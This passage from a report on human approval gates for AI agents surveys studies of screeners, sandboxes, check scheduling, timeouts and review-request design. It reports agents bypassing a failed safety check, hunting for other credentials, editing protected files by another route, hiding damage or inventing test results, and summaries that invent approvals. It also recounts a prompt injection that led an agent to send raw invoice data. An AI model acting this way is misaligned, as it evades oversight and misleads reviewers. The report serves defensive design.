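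Yang and colleagues next added one sentence to each request stating which files, owners and systems the agent could touch. They gave the screeners the same 132 actions to judge again, along with a set of permitted ones:

| Screener | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
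| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The researchers took the added sentences from the answer key, so this is a best case, and a real user might leave something out. Still, adding a single sentence reduced both kinds of error, whereas a stronger model didn't reliably help. Misses didn't fall in Codex or Qwen Code. They fell in Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict, which the software treats as a block, and false blocks on another set of permitted actions rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

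Stating the scope also helped the agents. When they repeated the tasks with the added sentences stating the scope, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. With the original wording, requests that named their target almost never led to an out-of-scope action, while the broadest requests led to one 31% to 75% of the time. The chance of harm therefore depends on the task's wording as well as the type of action.

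For the server company, this suggests asking a person what the task covers instead of asking about each deletion. An answer such as "Delete only temporary files that belong to the maintenance account, and nothing on a database server" would settle dozens of requests. The person who assigned the task should write this limit, since a reviewer from another team might not know it either.

### Predicting decisions from past approvals

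Software could also learn from a person's earlier decisions and answer new requests on their behalf. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, using requests to share personal data. They asked 205 people what they would let an AI assistant share in various situations, then trained a system to answer for each person based on that person's answers and those of people with similar preferences.

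The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. People had agreed to share in 69% of cases, so always granting access would have been right that often. When people wanted to refuse, the system wrongly granted access in 15.2% of cases. Its confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time, but they covered only 25.9% of requests.

It did best on low-risk data. Its accuracy was 100% for fitness goals but 59% for payment details, where people disagreed more. If the same pattern holds for agents' actions, prediction would mostly remove requests that a simple "allow" rule could handle and leave the difficult ones for reviewers.

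The participants answered survey questions about their preferences. Approval logs are a worse source of training data because many of the clicks may be habit. A system trained on the clicks of Anthropic's testers would learn that dangerous commands are usually acceptable, and its predictions could still look very accurate.

People's clicks can even contradict what they have said they want. Before the simulated day in Yan's study, participants said how the assistant should handle several example actions. Some later had to decide on 56 cases of overreach that they had said it should never carry out, and they approved 24. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, but a system that learned from the clicks could not determine whether they had.

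Yan suggests a safer use of past approvals, where the software detects a pattern, such as repeated approval of messages to one colleague, and proposes a narrow rule for the person to confirm. The server company could use such a rule for deletions of old log files. The reviewer would then make one deliberate decision about log files, and the database copy would still need a separate decision.

### Making actions reversible

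A company can also reduce the need for approval by making an action less dangerous. The server agent could move the old database copy to cheaper storage for 90 days instead of deleting it. If someone then needed the copy, restoring it might cost $100 of an engineer's time. A mistake would then cost $100 instead of $50,000, and a reviewer who caught half of the mistakes would prevent an average of 5 cents of harm per request, so the move wouldn't need approval.

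The final deletion after 90 days would still be irreversible. By then, anyone who used the copy regularly would probably have noticed it had moved, but someone who needed it once a year might not.

Sandboxes also reduce the need to ask for approval, as the snapshot from Codex showed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes Claude Code's sandbox, which isolates commands from the network and lets the agent write only to its starting folder. But Anthropic notes that sandboxes take work to maintain, because each new ability must be configured separately and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. They are also less useful for the server company, whose agents exist to change real servers.

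A sandbox can also show what a command would do before it has any lasting effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there and records what changes. An AI model then reviews a short report of the effects. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them; otherwise it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

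Checking a command's effects helps when its text hides them. In one test, the user asked the agent to update a database with "make migrate", but the project's script also deleted three tables. Claude Code's screener allowed the command. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the safe part of the update.

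Of 682 tasks with a built-in danger, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, 14.8% with Claude Code's screener and 19.7% with no approval. In a second set of tasks, the harm was hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. Each dangerous tool had a harmless counterpart that looked the same from the outside. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 1% of the harmless ones. Without the report of effects, the same model wrongly blocked 62% of the harmless ones. Running a command in the sandbox added about half a second when the model approved the command.

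Caper wouldn't necessarily save the database copy. Its report would show that a large file had disappeared, as the agent had said it would, but not that the file was the only record of its kind. Caper also works only while the effects stay inside the sandbox. It disables the network because nobody can take back, for example, a password that has already been sent to another computer.

Rolling back the agent has a similar limit. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by groups of agents in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Restoring the agents to an earlier state would have been enough to fix 35 of them. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. The researchers also warn that a restored agent may repeat an action that has already taken effect, such as a payment.

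For actions that are easy to undo, Yan suggests a short countdown instead of a review request. The action goes ahead unless the person cancels it, and they can still reverse it afterwards. If the reviewer is away, there is almost no delay. With the same countdown, an irreversible action would also go ahead without the absent reviewer's approval, and no one could undo it.

Backups and undo are also reliable only if the agent can't damage them. If the server agents could delete the backups, one mistake could destroy both the data and the means of restoring it. The company should keep at least one set of backups that the agents can't access, so that protecting those backups doesn't depend on a screener or reviewer making the right decision.

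## Where to pause and what happens during the wait

Once the server company knows which actions need a person, it must decide when to involve them and what the agent should do until they answer. It may also want someone to check the ordinary work before it is finished, because a mistake at an early step can spoil every later one. Checking after every step finds a mistake at once but constantly interrupts the work. Checking only at the end is quick if the work is right, but if it is wrong, the agent may have to redo most of it.

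### Checking at every step, at the end or in between

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated which schedule of checks takes the least time. They began by watching eight people use existing agents for tasks such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. People first checked whether the final screen showed what they wanted. If it didn't, they usually went back through the steps from the beginning to find the one that went wrong, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid everything from that step on. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

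The researchers turned this pattern into a formula. Each step has its own chance of being right, and once one step is wrong, all later steps count as wrong too. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task correctly is:

T(i, j) = confirm + P(steps i+1 to j are all right) × V(j) + the sum, for each step m from i+1 to j, of P(m is the first wrong step) × [diagnose steps i+1 to m + correct step m + redo steps m to j + V(m − 1)]

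V(i) is the time remaining after step i on the best schedule, which is the smallest value of T(i, j) over all possible next checks j. The user always spends time on the check at j. If the work is right, only the steps after j remain. If step m was the first mistake, the user inspects the steps in order until they reach it, corrects it and waits for the agent to redo steps m to j. They then continue with everything before m verified. The calculation starts at the last step, where there is always a check, and works backwards.

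In Zhou and colleagues' example, a task has five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming the work, diagnosing one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. The example leaves out correction time because every mistake needs a correction no matter when the user finds it.

If only step 5 remains, V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), because the agent may get the step wrong again when it redoes it. This gives 1.53 units. If steps 4 and 5 remain, checking after each takes 3.06 units and checking once after both takes 2.39, so a single check is better. The same is true when steps 3 to 5 remain. Working back to the start gives these expected times, assuming the best schedule after the first check:

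| First check after step | Expected time (units) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 8.9 |

The best schedule therefore checks after the two unreliable steps and again at the end. Checking after every step would take 9.0 units, and checking only at the end would take 9.7. The timing of the next check also depends on what the user finds. If the first check shows that step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong, the next check comes after step 3.

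### How well the schedule worked

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on 48 participants, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Participants averaged 265 seconds with one check at the end and 229 seconds with intermediate checks, a reduction of 13.54%. Of the 48, 39 (81%) said they preferred the intermediate checks.

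The time saved depended on when the agent made its mistake. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% for early mistakes and 2% for those in the middle, but added 4.5% for late ones. Each check was also 38% quicker than a check of the whole task, since participants only had to think about the most recent steps.

These figures probably overstate the saving in ordinary use, because all the tasks in the comparison contained a mistake. At the success rates the researchers used to set the schedules, about a third of tasks would contain no mistake, and extra checks on those tasks would only add time. The exact positions of the checks may not matter much, because in simulations the calculated schedule was only slightly faster than placing the same number of checks at random.

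The formula also counts time spent waiting for the agent as the user's time. Someone who does other work while the agent redoes its steps loses less time when a mistake is found late, and they have to switch tasks for every extra check, so they would want fewer checks. The formula also assumes that the user recognises every mistake they look at, but in the researchers' preliminary study, people failed to find the error in 5 of 40 trials.

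### Pausing before what nobody can redo

The formula treats a mistake as lost time, which makes sense for a shopping basket but not for deleting the only copy of a database, which nobody can undo. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations of a 16-step task, an agent that got each step right 99% of the time needed only one check, at the end. The server company's agents make harmless requests 99.9% of the time, so under the same method a reviewer would discover the deletion only after it had happened.

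Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. The server company should therefore put a gate immediately before each irreversible action and use scheduled checks only for work it can repair. Checking the plan at the start could also help, since the largest savings came from catching early mistakes and users reject plans far more often than single actions.

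The order of the work matters too. If the agent removes temporary files and compresses logs before it asks to delete the database copy, it may free enough space that it doesn't need to ask. If it still does, the reviewer can see how much space the other steps freed.

### Stopping or doing other work

In the simplest arrangement, the agent stops until it gets an answer. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, an approval request pauses execution and can stay pending indefinitely. This is safe, but the agent does nothing useful while it waits.

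The agent could instead set the deletion aside and work on something else. This is risky if the other work depends on the reviewer's answer or changes the situation the reviewer is judging. For example, an agent that assumes it will get the space might start a large software update and fill the disk. The company could limit the agent to work that would be useful whether the reviewer approves or refuses. With six agents sharing a reviewer, a request takes about five minutes, so this limit may not be worth building for daytime waits, but it is much more useful for requests that wait overnight.

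An approval gate holds an action until a reviewer decides, so notifying someone while the action goes ahead doesn't count. Anthropic lets developers attach checks that run in the background, but warns that these can't block an action because the agent has already moved on. They suit logging. A company that used one for approval would find out about a deletion sooner but couldn't prevent it.

### Saving the task so it can resume

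For a wait of several hours, the software should save the task so that a restart or crash doesn't lose it. OpenAI's *Results and state* explains that a run interrupted for approval returns a snapshot and a list of pending actions instead of a final answer. A company can store the snapshot, shut the program down and reload the snapshot when the reviewer decides.

Resuming a paused task can repeat work. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves the task and waits indefinitely for an answer. LangChain, the company that makes it, warns that the whole step containing the pause then starts again, including any code before the pause. If that step opens a support ticket and then asks for approval, it will open a second ticket when the reviewer answers. This is a minor problem with a ticket but could be expensive with a payment. LangChain recommends putting such actions after the pause or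 making them safe to repeat.

The software may also change during the wait. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* advises storing a version marker with the saved task, in case the model, its instructions or its tools are different when the task resumes. Otherwise, a reviewer could approve a deletion proposed under old tool definitions that a newer version of the tool might handle differently.

The saved information can be out of date even if the software isn't. Resuming a Claude Code session restores, unchanged, the text that a developer's checks added earlier, and Anthropic notes that details such as times and version numbers become stale. An agent that resumes at 9 a.m. could still be using the previous evening's measurement of free disk space.

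### One request at a time or several together

Batching reduces the time reviewers spend switching between tasks. If each switch takes one minute and each review takes two, four separate requests take 12 minutes, while four related requests in one batch take 9. The reviewer can also see how the actions fit together. For example, deleting a database copy looks more dangerous when the same batch includes a request to delete the backups.

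OpenAI's toolkit collects all the approval requests an agent raises before it pauses, and the reviewer can approve or reject each one. But waiting to form a larger batch delays the earliest request, and a single button for the whole batch would encourage reviewers to approve requests without reading them, as Cigna's doctors did with denials.

The software also has to match each answer to the right request. When several parallel branches of a LangGraph task pause together, the application sends back each answer with the identifier of its request. But LangChain explains that within a single step, LangGraph matches answers to requests by their order. If the code skips a request or changes the order when it runs again, an approval for deleting a log file could be matched to the database copy.

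Some agents hand parts of a task to other agents, which may each ask for permission. Anthropic suggests allowing specific tools in advance to avoid the repeated prompts. The server company could reasonably do this for tools that read files, but doing it for tools that delete them would be a bad idea.

### When nobody answers

An approval gate needs a rule for when nobody answers, and the safest rule for an irreversible action is to refuse it. If a developer's approval function in Anthropic's toolkit doesn't respond within its time limit, 600 seconds by default for this kind of check, Claude Code blocks the action and tells the agent that the check timed out, and the agent continues. Earlier versions reported the timeout as a rejection by the user, which made unattended sessions stop and wait for input. The distinction matters because a timeout, unlike a rejection, is a reason to ask again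 later.

Refusal by default can still cause harm. If the agent asks to restart a failed server, each minute without an answer prolongs the outage. Where delay is harmful, the company could approve a limited response in advance, such as one restart, and require a person's approval for anything more.

A missing answer can also count as approval by accident. If a developer writes the check as a separate script and that script crashes or times out, Claude Code normally continues as though the check didn't exist, although its other permission rules still apply. Anthropic provides a setting that blocks the action instead. A check that times out can therefore block a deletion or let it through, depending on how the developer built it. The server company should test this by disconnecting its approval system and trying a harmless deletion.

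Passing an unanswered request to a backup reviewer makes a response more likely. If the main reviewer responds in time to 90% of requests, and the backup independently responds to 90% of the rest, only 1% go unanswered. But the backup may know less about the system, and both reviewers may miss a request for the same reason, such as a public holiday. The company still needs a rule for requests that neither answers.

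### Going ahead unless someone objects

With the countdown that Yan suggested for actions that are easy to undo, silence counts as approval. A countdown catches a harmful action only if someone sees the notice in time and recognises the problem:

catch rate with a veto = share of notices seen in time × catch rate among those seen

If the reviewer sees 60% of notices in time and recognises half of the harmful actions among them, the catch rate is 30%. Doubling the countdown doesn't help if the original and extended deadlines both fall during the night. The company could count only working hours, but the action would then wait almost as long as an ordinary review request.

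### Approvals that go out of date

A reviewer approves an action based on the situation they saw, which can change before the agent acts. LangChain advises developers to have the software reread facts such as prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause, before the agent acts on them. For a deletion, the software could check that the file hasn't changed, that nobody has started using it and that the disk still needs the space. If any check fails, the approval should expire and the reviewer should get a new request.

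A time limit on approvals is a useful addition because the software can't check every relevant fact. For example, a colleague may have decided to keep the copy without recording it anywhere. But if the limit is too short, say five minutes when an agent often takes ten to act on an approval, the reviewer will get the same requests repeatedly and pay less attention to them.

Approvals can also last too long because of how the reviewer gives them. In OpenAI's toolkit, an approval normally covers one call, but an "always approve" option extends it to future calls of the same tool. Someone who chose that option when approving the deletion of a log file could also approve the deletion of the database copy without seeing the request. Claude Code's screener treats an approval given in conversation as covering one named action unless the user says it is a standing permission.

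When approval happens outside the agent's software, such as in a company's ticketing system, the agent may resume because someone has pressed "continue" even though the request is still pending. LangChain recommends that the agent check the external system for a decision when it resumes, and pause again if there isn't one. If someone edits the request, it needs new approval.

### Continuing after a refusal

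Claude Code lets a blocked agent try another route, an approach Anthropic calls "deny-and-continue." The refusal includes an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block.

Deny-and-continue makes false refusals much less disruptive, because each one usually requires one retry instead of ending the session. At the 0.4% false refusal rate from Anthropic's March evaluation, a session with 200 harmless actions would have a 55% chance of at least one false refusal, so ending the session each time would make long tasks impractical.

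After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user decides whether to approve the action, and automatic screening resumes if they do. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the screener lacks information about the company's systems. That is plausible, because if each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, the chance of any given three in a row all being blocked would be about 1 in 16 million.

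These limits bring in a person only if someone is available. In Anthropic's March description, an unattended run ended when it reached a limit, but in the current version the latest action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. A company that leaves agents running overnight therefore can't rely on the limits to stop one that keeps trying.

Retries also give a harmful approach more chances to get through. If the screener independently caught 89% of attempts, an agent that tried three harmful ways of reaching the same result would get at least one through about 30% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a screener that catches a harmful approach once will probably catch it again. Most retries should also be harmless. But blocking each action separately doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop trying the harmful approach.

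Refusing one action may not make clear what else the agent should avoid. If the reviewer refuses to let the agent delete the database copy, it may be unclear whether the agent can still compress the copy, move it or empty its folder. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent's software release failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Another agent failed to log in to a service and began searching for other credentials. Neither agent was responding to a person's refusal, but both tried to get around an obstacle.

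Automatic rules can leave the same kind of gap. In Anthropic's example, a check stops the agent's file-editing tools from changing a settings file, but it doesn't run if the agent changes the file with a shell command. An "always reject" option like the one in OpenAI's toolkit is both too broad and too narrow. Applied to a deletion tool, it would stop the agent from deleting temporary files but not from overwriting the database copy with another tool.

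Reviewers can reduce this problem by explaining what they want to protect. "Keep this copy intact and readable, because it is the only record from before the migration" rules out far more than "no". Anthropic's toolkit lets the reviewer send the agent a reason, suggest an alternative or give it a new instruction. By contrast, when Claude Code's screener blocks an action, the agent usually learns only which rule it broke.

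Claude Code's screener rereads the user's limits from the conversation before each decision, but Anthropic warns that it can lose even a clear one when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. If the copy must survive, the company should also set a "never" rule for it and remove the agent's permission to change the file by any route.

### The database deletion at 6 p.m.

Suppose the agent asks to delete the database copy at 6 p.m., just after the reviewer leaves for the night. The disk has 24 gigabytes free and is filling at 2 gigabytes an hour, so it will be full at 6 a.m., three hours before the reviewer returns.

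If the agent treated silence as approval, it would delete the copy without human review, and a countdown of an hour or two would only delay the deletion. Treating silence as refusal would save the copy, but the disk would still fill up if the agent stopped working. The agent should save the request and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If compressing old logs frees 10 gigabytes, the disk will last until 11 a.m. and the deletion can wait for the reviewer.

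If the logs free only 4 gigabytes, the disk will be full at 8 a.m. The software should then contact the on-call engineer early in the evening, not at 5 a.m. when little time is left. The engineer may not know why the copy exists, but they can add storage without deciding whether to delete the copy. If they don't answer either, the copy should stay. A full disk might take a server out of service until morning, which could be expensive. But the company can get the server running again, whereas it can't recreate the copy.

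The software should update the request just before the reviewer sees it at 9 a.m., and check the same facts again right before deleting anything. For example, if a report read the copy at 2 a.m., the reviewer needs to know, because that means somebody still uses it.

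## What a review request should contain

A reviewer who arrives at 9 a.m. knows only what the request shows. If it shows only a command to delete a database copy and buttons to approve or reject it, the reviewer can't tell that a report used the copy at 2 a.m., even if the server's access log recorded it.

### Harm the command doesn't show

Many coding agents ask for approval by showing the command they want to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine because many Python projects have a setup file with that name, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. Longer commands can be just as hard to judge. In another example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the edit and searched the result. One of the answers would also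 have stopped Codex from asking about that editing command again.

The same command can have different effects depending on where it runs. Wu and colleagues, who built the Caper sandbox, give the example of "make clean && make", which normally deletes the last build's output and rebuilds the program. A file in each project defines what "clean" deletes, which might be a folder of temporary results in one project but include the source code and its history in another. A reviewer who saw only the command couldn't tell whether it would delete the source code.

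A reviewer can miss the harm in an action even when the request describes that action in full. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a supplier's note that contains hidden instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is allowed, the user has approved the recipient, and the file name is ordinary. To see the problem, the reviewer would need to know how the agent made the file.

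The database copy is a similar case. The delete command names a real file on the right server, but deleting that file is dangerous because the company's other backups all date from after the migration.

### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Hossain and colleagues designed a review request for cases like the invoice file, which they call the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It follows four principles:

- **Quote the user's instruction.** The user's exact words appear at the top, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on memory.
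- **Show the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from a record of what the software is about to run, because the agent's description could differ.
- **State the combined consequence.** A short statement above the buttons connects the action with earlier steps: the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and the action would send it to the auditor.
- **Link each claim to evidence.** The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement, and any gap in the record appears as a gap.

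The statement doesn't label the action as a violation. The reviewer has to compare the consequence with the instruction and decide.

The researchers tested the ledger on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four versions of the request and made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests, for a total of 960 decisions. The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. The first version was a prompt with only a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the action, and the third added the user's instruction and a full chronological log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the third but organised them by consequence.

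| Version | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

The catch rate rose from 45% with the bare prompt to 76% with the ledger. Almost three-quarters of that gain came from adding information, since the log alone raised the catch rate to 67.5%.

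The benefit of organising the information is much less certain. Participants approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more, so organisation may have made no difference to how many harmful requests people caught. It probably saved about 5 seconds per decision. A company that shows its reviewers bare commands should add the missing facts before it works on the layout.

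The extra information also has drawbacks. Decisions took twice as long with the ledger as with the bare prompt, which would halve the number a reviewer could make in an hour. Participants also found the work more demanding, and they refused 14.2% of harmless requests, compared with 8.3% with the bare prompt. The difference is only seven requests in 120, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, it matters a great deal at the server company, where 999 requests in 1,000 are harmless.

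The company can weigh these effects with the same rule it used to choose which actions go to a person. At its base rate, and leaving out the reviewer's extra 17 seconds, the harm prevented by replacing the bare prompt with the ledger outweighs the lost work only if a harmful action costs at least about 190 times what a harmless one is worth. The ratio is 2,500 for deleting the database copy ($50,000 against $20), well above that threshold. It is only 25 for deleting temporary files ($500 against $20), so a long request isn't worthwhile for them.

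The ledger also did not help with some of the hardest cases. When the harm depended on links across several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the ledger or the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed for these cases, and that a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

A company shouldn't expect a 76% catch rate from its own reviewers. Half of the requests in the study were harmful, so participants had good reason to read each one. A reviewer who sees one harmful request in 1,000 may learn to skip the consequence statement, as people do with other repeated text. The study also had only 20 people per version, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance.

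### More confidence without more accuracy

A clearer summary can make people more confident without improving their decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which employees of a large technology company checked the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants.

In the first study, participants could read a detailed list of the agent's steps but still missed errors. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the twelve completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

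The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants judged 39% of the faulty answers correctly when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each design came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

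For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to highlighted screenshots. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with it and 35 of 48 with the original display, which is not a meaningful difference. They found errors faster with the new interface, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

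The ledger study found a slight change in the opposite direction, with participants' confidence matching their accuracy better when they used the ledger than when they used the log. This may be because the ledger's statements were all correct, whereas the requirements list in the Magentic-UI study followed the agent's own account and could show a green tick beside a requirement the agent had only claimed to meet. The studies were also small and used different tasks, with one group judging proposed actions and the other judging finished answers. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong statement could mislead reviewers and propose testing this next.

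Participants in the Magentic-UI studies valued two kinds of information that most requests leave out. They praised the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. They also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. One participant ranked the requirements list first because "it showed what it seemed to be unable to find", while the other two summaries gave an unearned impression of confidence. The final interface therefore used different marks for requirements that the evidence contradicted and requirements that lacked enough evidence.

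### Who writes the summary

The agent is the easiest source of a summary because it can explain what it is trying to do, but it may not know what it has done. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* looked at how agents reacted after damaging files. Where the reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21% recognised the damage and apologised, and 11% made false claims, such as inventing test results. People are probably more likely to publish the worst cases, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often agents misdescribe ordinary work, but they are enough to show that a reviewer can't count on the agent to mention damage.

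Agents can also report permissions that nobody gave. On long tasks, the software often replaces most of the earlier conversation with a summary that the agent writes. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, checked these summaries against a record of what each agent was allowed to do. With two small open models, 0.1% and 1.3% of the summaries contained a false approval. In one case, a colleague approved a change and then withdrew the approval, but the summary still treated it as valid.

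These shares are small, but 0.1% is also the share of the server company's requests that are harmful. The errors also affected what the agents did next. When Chu reran the tasks from the same point with neutral text in place of the false approvals, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. In a later set of 48 runs, they fell less, from 17 to 11. Larger models may make fewer of these errors, but a review request should still quote the user's instruction from the stored conversation, with the name and time, and never from the agent's summary.

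The source of the description also affects how many bad requests AI reviewers catch. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), 15 language models caught 30% of bad requests when the agent wrote the description and 98% when trusted software generated it from the actual action. The study did not test human reviewers.

A separate model could read the command and the files it refers to, then predict what will happen. Wu and colleagues gave an AI reviewer either such predictions or the effects that Caper observes in its sandbox. Few of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with either method (3.9% with predictions and 7.8% with observations), but the reviewer blocked 62% of the harmless tasks when it saw predictions, compared with 1% when it saw observed effects. They think the predictions left the reviewer uncertain. A hurried person who was unsure might well approve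 the action instead.

Software that records actual events is therefore the best source for facts about the action. The ledger relies on software of this kind, a monitor that tracks which files the agent made from which others. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor identified 107 of 120 harmful actions, missed 7 and reported insufficient evidence for 6. It also raised 5 false alerts on 120 harmless actions. Detection of harm that depended on earlier steps fell from 86% to 60% when the researchers removed the links between files, and to 64% when some events were missing from the record.

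The monitor's misses would reduce the ledger's advantage in practice. If reviewers catch 76% of harmful requests when the statement is correct, but do no better than with a bare prompt on the 11% that the monitor misses, they would catch about 72% overall. If the missing or wrong statements led them to approve all of that 11%, they would catch about 68%, nearly the same as with a complete log.

A recorder also can't show the reviewer what the facts mean. It can show that a report read the database copy at 2 a.m., but not whether anyone would miss the report. The agent shouldn't interpret the facts alone, either. Wu and colleagues tested an agent that saw a list of its file changes after each command and could undo them. It undid changes in 66 of 102 dangerous tasks. Of the 36 tasks in which it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm.

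A review request should include the agent's explanation, because nothing else can show what the agent was trying to achieve. The request should label it as the agent's explanation and take the surrounding facts from other sources. A model can put recorded events into plain language, as long as every statement links to the event it describes.

A record also needs to be shortened before a person can use it. Salerno and colleagues found that 42.1% of practitioners sometimes skim or skip an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, yet many also wanted a lasting record of what agents do. Caper's typical report is under a kilobyte, perhaps 150 words, while the typical raw record is about 70 times longer. The report still includes the actual changes made to small text files, and when the researchers removed those, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7% of dangerous tasks.

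### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Many review requests could include a recommendation, such as a "low risk" label or a highlighted Approve button. This helps when the recommendation is right but can make reviewers less accurate when it is wrong.

In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check whether AI-written sentences were true. They focused on 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, while people working alone were right on about 69%.

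Some participants saw only the AI's search results and the passages it had selected as evidence. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences it had judged incorrectly, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for people working alone, so the evidence did not lower their accuracy. Participants who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than people working alone when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy did not reliably improve.

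Evidence that had helped participants earlier made no detectable difference in a later round, when the same pool had more practice. In that round, the version with the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A company may therefore need to change its review requests as its reviewers gain experience.

Showing more than one answer seems to mislead people less. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two leading answers to questions it was unsure about. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. Jain and colleagues also showed people two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, which neither helped nor misled them.

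These experiments used factual questions with correct answers, while approving an action also involves judging what the user wants. But they resemble an approval gate in that people saw cases where the AI had low confidence, which is also why many companies escalate actions to a person. On such requests, the screener's leaning is a poor guide, and the reviewer would do better with the facts that lowered the screener's confidence.

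A firm block from a screener deserves more weight. In Anthropic's experiment, the screener caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did, so a reviewer who ignored its blocks would usually make things worse. If a person can overrule a block, the request should show that the screener blocked the action and which rule it applied.

### A template

No experiment has tested all ten fields of the template below together. The ledger study supports quoting the instruction, showing the exact action and stating its effect. The work on Magentic-UI suggests listing what the agent assumed or couldn't find, and Jain and colleagues' results support showing evidence without a verdict. The fields for alternatives, deadline and default address the practical problems that arise when a reviewer refuses an action or doesn't respond.

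| Field | What it should show | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What will happen, in plain words, with the exact command available | The software that will run it |
| Target | The exact file, account or system, with its size, age and location | The software that will run it |
| Reason | Why the agent wants to do this, marked as its own explanation | The agent |
| Instruction it rests on | The user's exact words, including any limits, with name and time | The stored conversation |
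| Effect | What will change, including the combined result of earlier steps | Recorded events or a trial run |
| Reversibility | How to undo the action, at what cost and until when | The backup system |
| What was checked | Each fact the software looked up, when, and a link to the evidence | Recorded events |
| What is unknown | Failed or missing checks, and the agent's assumptions | Recorded events and the agent |
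| Alternatives | Other ways to reach the goal, with their costs | The agent and the company's rules |
| Deadline and default | When the answer is needed, why, and what happens without one | The company's rules |

A review request should give more detail about reversibility than a yes or no. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 40% of the damage with a known outcome was permanent, 31% was easy to repair and 29% took substantial work. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether someone can undo an action and which recovery method they would use. The software should confirm that the method covers the specific target. Version control, for example, may not include large files or files outside the project, and an agent may be able to delete the stored history.

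An empty field should read "not checked". If the software leaves the field out, a reviewer may assume that someone looked and found nothing wrong. Hossain and colleagues suggest that when the monitor lacks evidence, the case should go to a person with a description of what is missing. In their test, the agent finished only 77% of its harmless tasks when the record was incomplete and those cases were blocked automatically.

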